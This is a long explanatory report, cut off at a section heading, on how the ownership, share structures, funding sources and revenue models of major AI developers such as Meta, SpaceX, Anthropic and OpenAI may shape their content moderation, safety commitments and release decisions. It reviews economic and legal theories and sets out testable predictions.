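# How Ownership and Funding Shape AI Companies' Decisions on Content Moderation and Safety

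## Who owns, funds and controls the main AI companies

A few companies build the most capable AI models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These companies differ in who funds them and who can appoint or dismiss their leaders. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft are large publicly traded corporations whose older businesses pay for their AI work. Meta and SpaceX are also publicly traded, but each has a founder who holds most of the votes. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's.

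Critics often attribute AI companies' conduct to these ownership and funding arrangements. They argue that a company that relies on advertising, needs to keep attracting investors, or depends on one founder's judgement will make different choices about what its models may say and how much to test them before release. The claim is plausible, but testing it against evidence first requires separating the different kinds of decision and ownership it combines.

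### What the companies decide

Content moderation originally meant a social network's work to remove, label or demote users' posts. A chatbot's words come from the company's own product, so for an AI model the term covers the rules on what the model may say, show or help with, and the means of enforcing them. The company starts with a usage policy, a public list of what customers may not do, such as commit fraud or make sexual images of children. Engineers then train the model to decline such requests. People or other models grade sample answers, including refusals, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those graded highly. Separate filters, usually smaller models called classifiers, check requests or draft answers and can block them. The company can also ban a user's account.

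These layers fail in different ways. Users can sometimes get a trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A filter may catch what training missed, but it will also block some innocent requests. Bans come only after misuse, and they can't stop people from using a model they have downloaded to their own machines.

SpaceX has to moderate both the social network X and the chatbot Grok, since it owns them. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, the company listed classifiers and filters, human review, age controls, watermarks on some outputs and country-specific restrictions where laws require them. It also warned that testing and moderation might need substantial investment. One reason owners might care about moderation is that it costs money, as does failing to moderate when regulators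 or customers object.

A safety commitment is a company's public promise to test, limit, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions. Developers usually set out these promises in a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A typical commitment might be to hold back a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon until certain protections work. The promise places little burden on the company until a model meets the condition. The company must then keep the promise, rewrite it or break it.

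The release decision is the choice of whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available. A company can confine a model to its own staff, offer it to a few customers, put it on a public website, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which anyone can then download and nobody can recall.

A company might tolerate crude jokes and still keep all its promises about testing, while a competitor moderates language strictly but releases models early. Evidence that ownership affects one of these decisions therefore does not show whether it affects the others. Stricter moderation is also not always better, because people disagree about what a chatbot should refuse.

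### Shares, votes and boards

A share carries an economic right and a voting right. The economic right is a claim on the company's profits and on its value if someone buys it. The voting right is a say in electing directors and in approving large changes such as a merger. The directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive and staff make most decisions about products. Shareholders do not vote on whether to release a model, so an owner's influence on what a chatbot says is indirect unless the owner is also the chief executive, as at Meta and SpaceX.

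Directors have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to act loyally and carefully for the company and those it is run for. In an ordinary American corporation, that mostly means serving the shareholders' financial interests, although courts give directors wide room to judge how. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a broader duty. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's for-profit company is also a PBC.

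When each share carries one vote, whoever invests the most money has the most say. Dual-class shares break that link. At Meta, the public buys shares with one vote each, while Mark Zuckerberg holds almost all of a second class with ten votes each. An April 2026 filing by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues, put his share of the votes at about 61%. His economic stake was roughly 13%, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. A proposal to end the arrangement received 26.5% of the vote in May 2026, by corpgov's count in *Meta AGM Results*. Because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, it would have failed even if every other shareholder had backed it. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document sent to shareholders before the annual vote, the directors say the structure lets them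 and the managers focus on the long term.

Dual-class share structures have become common among technology companies. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Across all industries, the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

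SpaceX shows how far votes and money can part. In June 2026 the company sold 638.9 million one-vote shares and raised about $85.7 billion, as reported in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Set against the share counts in the prospectus, the buyers received about 5% of the stock and about 1% of the votes. Elon Musk came out of the offering with some 46% of the stock and 82.3% of the votes. Part of that stock, 1.3 billion shares, will become fully Musk's only on meeting performance and other conditions, but Musk can vote it already. (The 85.1% in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) is Musk's position before the offering, and it counts shares that Musk had only an option to buy.)

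Nasdaq, where SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic all trade, defines a controlled company as one in which a single person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, or fully independent committees to choose directors and set executives' pay. SpaceX told investors that it would use some of these exemptions. It expected its three-member pay and nominations committee to include Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm, Valor, holds SpaceX shares and leases computing equipment to the company. Companies can choose not to use the exemptions. Zuckerberg holds well over half of Meta's votes, but Meta describes its own pay and nominations committee as made up solely of independent directors.

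Anthropic separates votes from money almost entirely. The company has five classes of stock. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds another special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold a class with full economic rights and no vote, except in a few cases required by law. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the general vote fills three of the seven board seats and the trust fills four. The co-founders' 50.1% therefore gives them less control than Zuckerberg's 61% or Musk's 82%, because it cannot by itself elect most of the directors.

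OpenAI also separates control from ownership, but by a different method. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the equity in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Those percentages are more than a year old, and any shares OpenAI has issued since will have diluted them. The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

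### Where the capital comes from

Few companies earn enough from sales to pay for the data centres, chips and electricity needed to train and run large models. Meta can come close. It reported operating income of $83.3 billion for 2025 and another $22.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). A company with that much income can build a model without outside funding, so outsiders have little bargaining power.

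SpaceX is further from covering its spending with its own earnings. Its satellite internet business, Starlink, is the core of a segment that earned $4.4 billion from operations in 2025. The AI segment, which includes X and Grok, lost $6.4 billion, and the company spent another $12.7 billion on AI equipment and buildings, more than it spent on rockets and satellites combined. SpaceX borrowed to cover part of the shortfall, and much of the money from the June offering went to existing creditors. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had pledged more than three-quarters of the proceeds in advance, some to buy radio spectrum and the rest to repay debt held by Valor, X and investors in xAI, the Musk company that developed Grok.

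Companies without a profitable parent begin with venture capital. Venture funds pool money from pension schemes, university endowments and wealthy people, and buy stakes in young private companies. Their managers expect most of these companies to fail and a few to return many times the investment. The funds get their money back when a company lists on an exchange or a buyer acquires it, so they want fast growth and an eventual sale.

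The term "venture-backed" has become less accurate as funding has grown. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, at a valuation of $183 billion, its investors included venture firms such as Lightspeed, but also Fidelity and BlackRock, which manage ordinary people's savings, and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund (Anthropic, 2025). In May 2026 it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, about five times the September figure. The company went public on 19 November 2026 in an offering of $93.5 billion. It received $91.6 billion of that before fees, and selling shareholders received the rest (Anthropic, 2026).

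Seven companies also paid $26 billion for non-voting shares: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. These are strategic investors, meaning companies that invest in an AI developer and also supply it, buy from it or compete with it. According to Zinner, five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases in the October filing. Much of what suppliers invest will return to suppliers as payment.

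Competing AI companies also have financial ties to one another. Fortune (2026) reported that Google, which sells the rival model Gemini, held about 14% of Anthropic in June 2026, under a contractual ceiling of 15%, and had committed in April to invest up to $40 billion more. Google also owns shares in SpaceX, and a Google executive, Donald Harrison, sits on the SpaceX board. Anthropic's announcement of its May funding round, republished by the investor GIC, listed Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX as suppliers of computing capacity. According to Axios, the contract with SpaceX, which owns Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude, is worth $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, so SpaceX stands to earn a large part of its income from Anthropic.

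Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such ties change anyone's behaviour. A supplier that can delay chips, or withhold financing until its customer meets a milestone, has leverage that its non-voting shares do not give it. But as Zinner points out, the existence of those contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

OpenAI also depends on outside capital. It filed confidential papers for a listing in June 2026, when its valuation stood at $852 billion, and the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) that the company was losing more money than it made. In its statement on the filing, OpenAI said it had not settled on a date because some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". It did not name them, but the remark is some evidence that its managers expect a listing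 to constrain them.

### The companies in December 2026

| Company | Listing status | Who holds the votes | Largest outside investors | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Gemini) | Listed | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together just over half, through ten-vote shares | Fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock | Advertising, then cloud customers |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Listed | One vote per share; no controlling holder | Vanguard and BlackRock | Business customers for software and cloud |
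| Meta (Muse) | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | Vanguard and BlackRock | Advertising |
| SpaceX (Grok, X) | Listed since 12 June 2026 | Elon Musk, about 82% | Valor, with 6.7% of the one-vote shares; Google | Starlink subscriptions, new capital, debt |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Seven co-founders jointly, 50.1% of the general vote; the trust elects four of seven directors | Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4%, both without general votes | Business customers, new capital |
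| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Private; filed confidentially to list in June 2026 | OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025; SoftBank | Subscriptions, business customers, new capital |
| Mistral (France) | Private | No public breakdown | ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, about 11% in September 2025 | Business customers, new capital |
| DeepSeek (China) | Private | Founder Liang Wenfeng | None when it began in 2023 | Profits of Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer |
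| Alibaba (China; Qwen) | Listed | One vote per share, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Dispersed institutional funds | Online retail, then cloud customers |

Microsoft is the only one of the nine companies with the standard structure of a listed corporation, with dispersed shareholders, one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Every other listed company in the group has an arrangement that partly or wholly prevents public shareholders from choosing its directors. DeepSeek is unusual for a private start-up because it began without venture investors, as its founder already had a profitable business to draw on.

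### Why "listed" and "founder-controlled" are poor categories

The categories of listed, venture-backed and founder-controlled overlap too much to sort these companies into groups and compare how each group behaves. SpaceX and Meta are both listed and founder-controlled. After years of venture funding, Anthropic became a listed company whose founders control a majority of the general vote, but it remained a PBC with a trust that elects most of its board. Musk has controlled Grok throughout its corporate changes. His private start-up xAI launched it, SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX went public in June.

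Anthropic's founders gained 50.1% of the votes when the company listed its shares, and $26 billion from suppliers and competitors came in at the same closing. If the company loosened or tightened its safety commitments in 2027, the timing alone would not show whether public shareholders, the founders' new votes, the suppliers, or none of them caused the change.

It is more useful to ask who supplies each company's capital, who holds the votes and who pays for the product. Two companies can share one answer and differ on another, which makes at least some comparisons possible.

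Capital matters because a company that must raise money again soon has to convince outsiders to provide it. Meta and SpaceX each have a controlling founder, but only Meta can finance its models from current profits. The two companies should make similar decisions on moderation and safety if founder control matters more, whereas SpaceX's decisions should be closer to OpenAI's if the need for money matters more.

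Voting rights determine who can overrule a company's managers. A nonprofit foundation can in principle dismiss OpenAI's board over a safety question, while nobody can remove Musk at SpaceX without his consent. Knowing who holds this power is not enough to predict how often they will use it, or what a founder without such a check will do. A founder whom shareholders can't overrule is free to delay a profitable model, but also to ignore a public outcry.

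Paying customers have no vote in how an AI company is run, but they can take their business elsewhere. Meta tells its shareholders that "our business model is ads so our services can be free", which means advertisers, who dislike appearing beside offensive material, pay for what users see. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and a bank or hospital will want a chatbot that does not embarrass it. Individual subscribers may resent refusals that a corporate buyer would welcome. Customer pressure could lead a company to moderate strictly even if its owners do not care about moderation, and someone who looked only at who owns the company would wrongly credit the owners.

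This last possibility is a confounder, something other than ownership that differs between companies and could explain why they behave differently. A simple comparison cannot rule out such explanations, because there are only nine companies and almost as many combinations of capital, votes and customers.

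## What economic theory predicts

Simple comparisons cannot settle whether ownership matters, so it helps to know beforehand what pattern to look for. Economists and legal scholars have proposed several theories of how owners might make a company more or less careful. Most come from work on prisons, hospitals, power stations and ordinary corporations. They imply different patterns for AI developers, and some imply that ownership hardly matters.

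### Quality that customers cannot check

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a prison itself rather than hire a private company. A contract can fix the price and the number of cells, but it cannot list everything that makes a prison safe, such as how well the company trains its guards. The company can therefore save money on training without breaking the contract.

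"The Proper Scope of Government" models a manager who makes two kinds of effort. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort *i* on improving quality adds β(i), net of what the improvement costs. The socially best level of cost cutting is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, so that the last unit of effort saves just enough to cover both the effort and the lost quality. A private owner keeps the savings and bears none of the lost quality, and so cuts too far, to where c′(e) = 1. The owner also improves quality too little, because the government must agree to pay for any improvement and the two sides split the gain. A public employee needs permission for every change and has little incentive to cut costs or improve quality. Private ownership is therefore always cheaper in the model, while quality may be better or worse.

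Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is like training guards in that customers can't easily judge how well it was done. They can see whether a chatbot writes good code, but not how hard its developer looked for signs that it could help someone build a weapon. The people harmed might not even be customers. Hart and colleagues point out that the problem disappears when buyers can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, because a supplier that cuts corners then has to accept a lower price. The theory therefore predicts that AI companies will work harder on faults that users notice than on rare disasters. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, similarly argues that a company whose model stopped inventing facts would win customers, whereas spending money to prevent rare catastrophes brings no dependable advantage.

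Listed, venture-backed and founder-controlled companies should behave alike in this respect, but differently from nonprofits, because somebody in each company keeps the savings. Separating owners from managers does not change this, because they can share the savings.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, explained why even a selfish founder might choose a legal form that bars the founder from taking profits. In their model, customers pay before they receive the product, and no court can verify its quality. Shoddy work harms the founder in ways other than lost money, such as a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience. If that harm is equivalent to losing *b* for each unit of quality withheld, a founder who keeps the profits raises quality until producing another unit costs *b*, so that c′(q) = b. The founder of a nonprofit can enjoy a surplus only as perks such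 as good offices and long holidays, which are worth a fraction *d* of their price to the founder. That founder therefore raises quality further, until d × c′(q) = b. Customers expect the higher quality and pay more for the product.

Suppose that skipping a safety test saves $10 million but harms the founder's reputation, and that the founder values that harm at $6 million. A founder who can keep the $10 million skips the test, but one who can take it only as perks worth $5 million to them runs it.

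The same arithmetic applies to dual-class shares, which Glaeser and Shleifer did not consider. A founder with 13% of the economic rights, roughly Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta, would gain $1.3 million from skipping the test, so would run it. A small economic stake weakens the founder's incentive to save money on safety, provided the founder cares about the result for some other reason.

The nonprofit promise works only if the founder cannot convert the company later and keep the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law prevented this fairly well. They also found that nonprofit status loses its appeal as potential profits grow, because perks are a poor way to enjoy a very large sum. OpenAI's history fits that result. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's 2015 charter "irrevocably dedicated" its property to safe AI research. OpenAI added a for-profit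 arm with capped returns in 2019, and in October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, mostly held by investors and staff. If Glaeser and Shleifer are right, each step should have weakened OpenAI's reasons to be careful.

### Harm larger than the company

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed why this leads to carelessness. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since either would take everything they have. In the model, spending *x* on care lowers the probability, p(x), of an accident that causes harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. A risk-neutral company whose assets *y* are less than *h* minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it takes less care, or none if its assets are small enough.

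Suppose two companies have built the same model. Releasing it now carries a 2% chance of $100 billion in harm, and waiting until it is safe costs $1 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so waiting is better for society. A company worth $10 billion can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is only $0.2 billion and it releases the model. A company worth $2 trillion would have to pay in full, so it expects to lose $2 billion and waits. For a company worth $50 billion, the expected loss from releasing equals the cost of waiting.

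The result depends on full liability and accurate estimates of the risk. If victims could recover only 40% of their losses in court, the larger company would expect to lose $0.8 billion and would also release the model. It would do the same if its managers put the chance of disaster at 0.5% when it was 2%. The example also assumes that waiting costs both companies $1 billion, which is a tenth of the smaller company's value but a much smaller share of the larger one's. If waiting cost the smaller company only $100 million, it would wait too.

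The prediction also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability a company pays whenever it causes harm, and under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that negligence gives poorer companies the better incentive, because proper care frees them from liability. Shavell (2005) added that people with too few assets also engage in risky activities too often, which for AI would mean that some companies train dangerous models they should not train. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, however, parties with too few assets can sometimes be too careful, though never where precautions reduce the size of the harm but not its probability.

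Trout examined which AI companies would be judgment-proof against a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and would survive. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably would not, and Trout had doubts about OpenAI and Anthropic, which was then valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic has since raised more than four times the $20 billion in its stock-market offering alone, and OpenAI's valuation is now far above that amount too. On this theory, both companies should have become more careful as they grew richer, regardless of any change in ownership, and the remaining danger should lie with smaller developers. However, a disaster costing tens of trillions of dollars would exceed the value of every company in the industry.

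Trout doubts that the judgment-proof problem explains much. Shavell's model counts only a company's present financial assets and leaves out future profits and non-financial goals. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is a change from Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which recommended compulsory insurance partly to deal with judgment-proof developers.

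### Investors who want growth, and want it soon

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that venture funds hoping for "one or two 'home runs'" have reason to encourage risky strategies.

Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 companies and hopes to return $600 million to its backers. One company can grow cautiously, with a 90% chance of tripling the fund's money, or rush, with a 5% chance of multiplying the money 60 times and a 95% chance of losing it all. On average, the fund would get back $27 million if the company is cautious and $30 million if it rushes. The averages are close, but only rushing could reach the fund's target by itself. An employee with one job and no other investments might well prefer caution. If the company rushes and harms outsiders, the fund still loses no more than its $10 million.

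This pressure should be greatest in young companies. Investors who bought Anthropic shares in its May 2026 funding round could not hope for a sixtyfold return, because the company would have to be worth about $58 trillion. Large start-ups that lose money face a different pressure, according to Trout. If they stop growing, they lose their backers and may have to close or sell themselves to a more aggressive buyer. Falling behind a competitor is a more immediate threat to their survival than a rare accident.

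Companies with public shareholders face pressure over quarterly earnings. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed how this pressure could make managers short-sighted even if investors are perfectly rational. Investors cannot see everything that a company does for its future, so they use this quarter's earnings to predict later ones. Managers who want a high share price now can raise current earnings by postponing work that would have paid off later. Investors expect this and discount the figures, which hurts any manager who doesn't do it. If investors assume that every company has inflated its earnings by $100 million, an honest company looks $100 million weaker than it is. All managers therefore postpone work, and their companies lose the value of that work even though investors are not fooled.

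Safety research is easy to postpone because its costs are immediate, while its benefit may be that an accident never happens. John Downer, whom Trout quotes, adds that managers stay in their jobs for only a few years, so it is hard to hold them responsible for very rare events.

Of the nine companies, Microsoft should face this pressure most, because ordinary shareholders can vote out its directors. Zuckerberg and Musk can ignore a falling share price for longer, at least until they need to sell new shares. A private company about to raise money is in much the same position as a listed one, because it must also impress investors who know less than its managers do. Just before a funding round, OpenAI might therefore behave more like Microsoft than Meta does, even though Meta is listed and OpenAI is not.

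### Founders with more votes than money

Legal scholars disagree about whether founders should have such protection. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that a founder may see value in a plan that investors cannot yet judge. A founder with control can pursue the plan without the risk of being dismissed before it has had time to work, and if it succeeds, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares. Investors accept less voting power in exchange for the chance of that gain. The argument also applies to safety, because a founder with control who believed that a model was dangerous could hold it back for a year despite shareholders' complaints.

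*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, 2017) accepts that a founder's leadership may be valuable at first but argues that the case for giving founders extra votes weakens with time. The founder's skills may go out of date as the industry changes. Founders also tend to sell shares while keeping their votes, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder can hold half the votes with about 9% of the stock. With a 13% stake in Meta, Zuckerberg loses $130 million when a mistake costs the company $1 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want the extra votes to expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders renew them.

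Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about founders who keep control with a small stake, but by Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning, a small stake also makes saving money on safety less tempting. The two arguments are compatible because financial gains and losses both matter less to a founder with many votes and few shares, so personal beliefs, reputation and ambition count for more. Founder control should therefore produce a wide spread of behaviour, with some companies much stricter than average and others much laxer, and abrupt changes when a founder's opinions change. Comparing the average behaviour of founder-controlled companies with that of other companies could miss this completely.

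### Shareholders who own a little of everything

Many of the largest shareholders in listed companies are funds that hold stock in almost every company on the market. If an AI model damaged banks, hospitals and software firms, such a fund would lose money on all of them, so it might want more caution than the AI company does.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of the $10 billion company in the earlier example and 5% of every other listed company. A disaster would wipe out the AI company and do another $60 billion of damage to the rest. Releasing the model therefore gives the fund a 2% chance of losing 5% of $70 billion, which is an expected loss of $70 million. Its share of the cost of waiting is $50 million, so the fund would rather wait, even though the company on its own would not. But the fund has no financial reason to count harm to people or to companies it does not own. Waiting may also cost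 the fund more than the example assumes, because other companies in its portfolio might have profited from using the new model.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that shareholders are also citizens who care about things other than their returns, so a company that serves them should consider those things too. This matters most where preventing harm is cheaper than repairing it. Their example, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* retells, is that not burning coal is cheaper than removing the pollution afterwards. Publishing a model's weights is a more extreme case, because it is irreversible.

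Hart and Zingales also explain why decent shareholders may still end up owning a harmful company. A bidder might offer a high price for a clean company, intending to make it dirty and more profitable. Each small shareholder knows that their own shares will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. The bidder wins even if most shareholders wanted the company to stay clean. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate such bids and make the company dirtier themselves. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

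The funds' preference for caution should have little effect at Meta and SpaceX, where the founder can outvote them. It could matter at Microsoft if enough funds acted together.

### Whether profit pressure wears a mission away

Hart and Zingales used the term *amoral drift* for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments over time. They suggested that founders could resist it with protective clauses in the charter, extra votes for themselves, or a board like that of a charitable foundation. All of these take power from ordinary shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both built similar structures.

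*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies guarded against the wrong people. The chapter calls their staff and suppliers "superstakeholders" because they own shares and also provide skilled work and computing power that the companies cannot easily replace. A salaried employee usually wants a stable employer, and a supplier with unpaid bills wants a solvent customer, but once they own shares, they stand to gain from bigger risks. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares, the second in February 2024. Between those sales, in November 2023, its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The chapter acknowledges that its reading of this episode as drift is speculative.

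It appeared when Anthropic was still private. The listing did not bring back the takeover threat that Hart and Zingales described, because a bidder who bought every share on the exchange could not elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's staff and suppliers do have more money at stake than before.

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, agrees in an article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, that formal control does not reduce the informal power of investors, founders and suppliers. But Weiss doubts that the special structures were needed. Directors of an ordinary corporation can defend spending on safety as good for its long-term value, and courts seldom second-guess them. Independent guardians may have purer motives than the founders but know less about the product, so they could miss a danger that a founder would catch. Capping investors' profits can also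 backfire, because owners with little left to gain have less reason to give up money now for a safer company later. If Weiss is right, a company's legal form should make little difference to its conduct.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter argue, in a paper whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, that mission guardians at Ben & Jerry's harmed both its investors and its mission.

The chapter proposes that a company could give staff more shares when it meets safety targets, or borrow on terms that penalise it for abandoning its mission. But somebody would have to measure safety, and share awards usually pay out after about three years, while the worst risks may take longer to appear. The loans would need lenders willing to accept low returns, and there are few of those.

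Amoral drift is a plausible account of AI companies' behavior, but it is hard to test. If a company weakens a safety commitment, the cause could be drift, competition, or an honest change of mind about the danger. The chapter's version predicts more specifically that commitments should weaken as staff shareholdings and dependence on suppliers grow, even if the charter stays the same.

### Races that no owner can leave

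Competition might lower safety whoever owns the companies. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) set out a simple model in *Racing to the precipice*. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care builds powerful AI first, and the probability of disaster is one minus the winner's care. The longer a team's lead, the more care it can take and still win. The danger grows with the teams' hostility to one another, and can grow when more teams join or when they learn how far the others have got. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that those willing to abandon safety may win the race.

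Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons AI companies move too fast. First, a company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market. Second, it bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would also destroy its competitors. With three equal companies, each counts only a third of the harm to the industry and none of the harm to people outside it.

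Gan borrows the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. A common limit on their research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Removing competition for the market but leaving the shared danger would close more than 90% of the gap between those two risks, or 69% of the gap if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Market competition accounts for less of the gap if the shared danger is removed first, and averaging the two orders puts its share at 65% and 44%, respectively. The model is not evidence of how fast real companies race, because Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose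 the assumed speed. It is more useful for explaining why one company's restraint achieves so little, since its competitors slow down only part of the way.

The companies in Gan's model are identical and have no particular owners. Ownership could still matter when an investor or a company holds shares in competing companies. An investor with equal stakes in all three companies would not care which of them won. Google has slightly less reason to beat Claude because it owns a stake in Anthropic. That stake is probably too small to change anyone's decisions, and it gives Google no general voting rights that it could use to slow Anthropic down.

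Laboratory evidence supports the general idea. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also reacted to what their opponent had just done. The game involved no shareholders or founders, and people playing a game differ from a board of directors, but the result suggests checking whether a company had just fallen behind when it loosened a safety commitment.

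### Advertising, subscriptions and what a chatbot may say

Most of these arguments concern safety and release decisions. The closest models for content moderation are those of social networks, and their predictions depend on who pays.

In *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Yi Liu, Pinar Yildirim and John Zhang (2022) model a social network whose users differ in how extreme their views are. Removing extreme posts drives away some of the people who wrote them and attracts others who found them unpleasant. Advertising revenue depends on the number of users, whereas subscription revenue also depends on how much each user will pay. In the model, a network funded by advertising is more likely to moderate, but one funded by subscriptions removes more posts when it does. The subscription network also gains more reliably from better moderation technology,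 because it can charge users for the improvement.

In *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, Leonardo Madio and Martin Quinn model a social network whose advertisers fear that appearing beside offensive material will hurt their reputation. The network may remove less of this material than is best for society when users and advertisers both tolerate it, and more than is best when users enjoy it but advertisers do not.

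A chatbot company does not lose authors when it blocks an answer, so that part of the first model does not apply. The conflict between users who resent refusals and advertisers who want a safe setting remains. A chatbot funded by advertising should avoid sex, violence and bitter political arguments, while one funded by individual subscriptions can allow more of what its customers want. OpenAI, which began to show advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, may move towards stricter limits. Business customers should also push a company towards strictness. None of this implies much about dangerous capabilities, which advertisers seldom see.

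In these models, an ordinary investor and a controlling founder would choose the same rules because both want to maximize revenue. A founder who cares about other things might choose different rules. If a chatbot's rules change when its owner changes but its customers do not, revenue is a poor explanation for the change.

### Predictions to test

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
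|---|---|---|
| Quality customers cannot check | Companies fix faults that users notice before they address rare disasters; nonprofit control reduces the difference | Ordinary for-profit companies test for rare disasters as thoroughly as OpenAI |
| Harm larger than the company | Poorer companies release riskier models, whoever owns them | Companies take the same risks, or more, as they grow richer |
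| Venture funding | Risk-taking is greatest in young, small companies | Start-ups delay risky models as often as large companies do |
| Earnings pressure | Microsoft, and private companies about to raise money, postpone safety work | Safety work does not vary with earnings dates or funding rounds |
| Founder control | Founder-controlled companies differ widely and change course suddenly | They resemble one another and change slowly |
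| Diversified shareholders | Large funds press for caution, with little effect where a founder holds most votes | Funds oppose costly safety measures even where their votes count |
| Amoral drift | Commitments weaken as staff shareholdings and dependence on suppliers grow | Commitments hold or tighten while both grow |
| Racing | Companies loosen commitments when they fall behind, under any owner | A company that is behind keeps a commitment that costs it sales |
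| Source of revenue | Moderation follows advertisers, subscribers or business customers | Rules change with the owner while the customers stay the same |

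## What charters, trusts and share classes permit

Several of these predictions depend on who can overrule a company's managers. A founder's change of opinion matters more when nobody can block it, and a mission guardian (a person or body meant to put the mission above investors' profits) cannot prevent drift from the mission without real powers. Charters, share terms and trust agreements set out those powers, so they are good evidence of who is allowed to put safety above profit, but not of whether anyone will do so. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

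### Anthropic's five classes of stock

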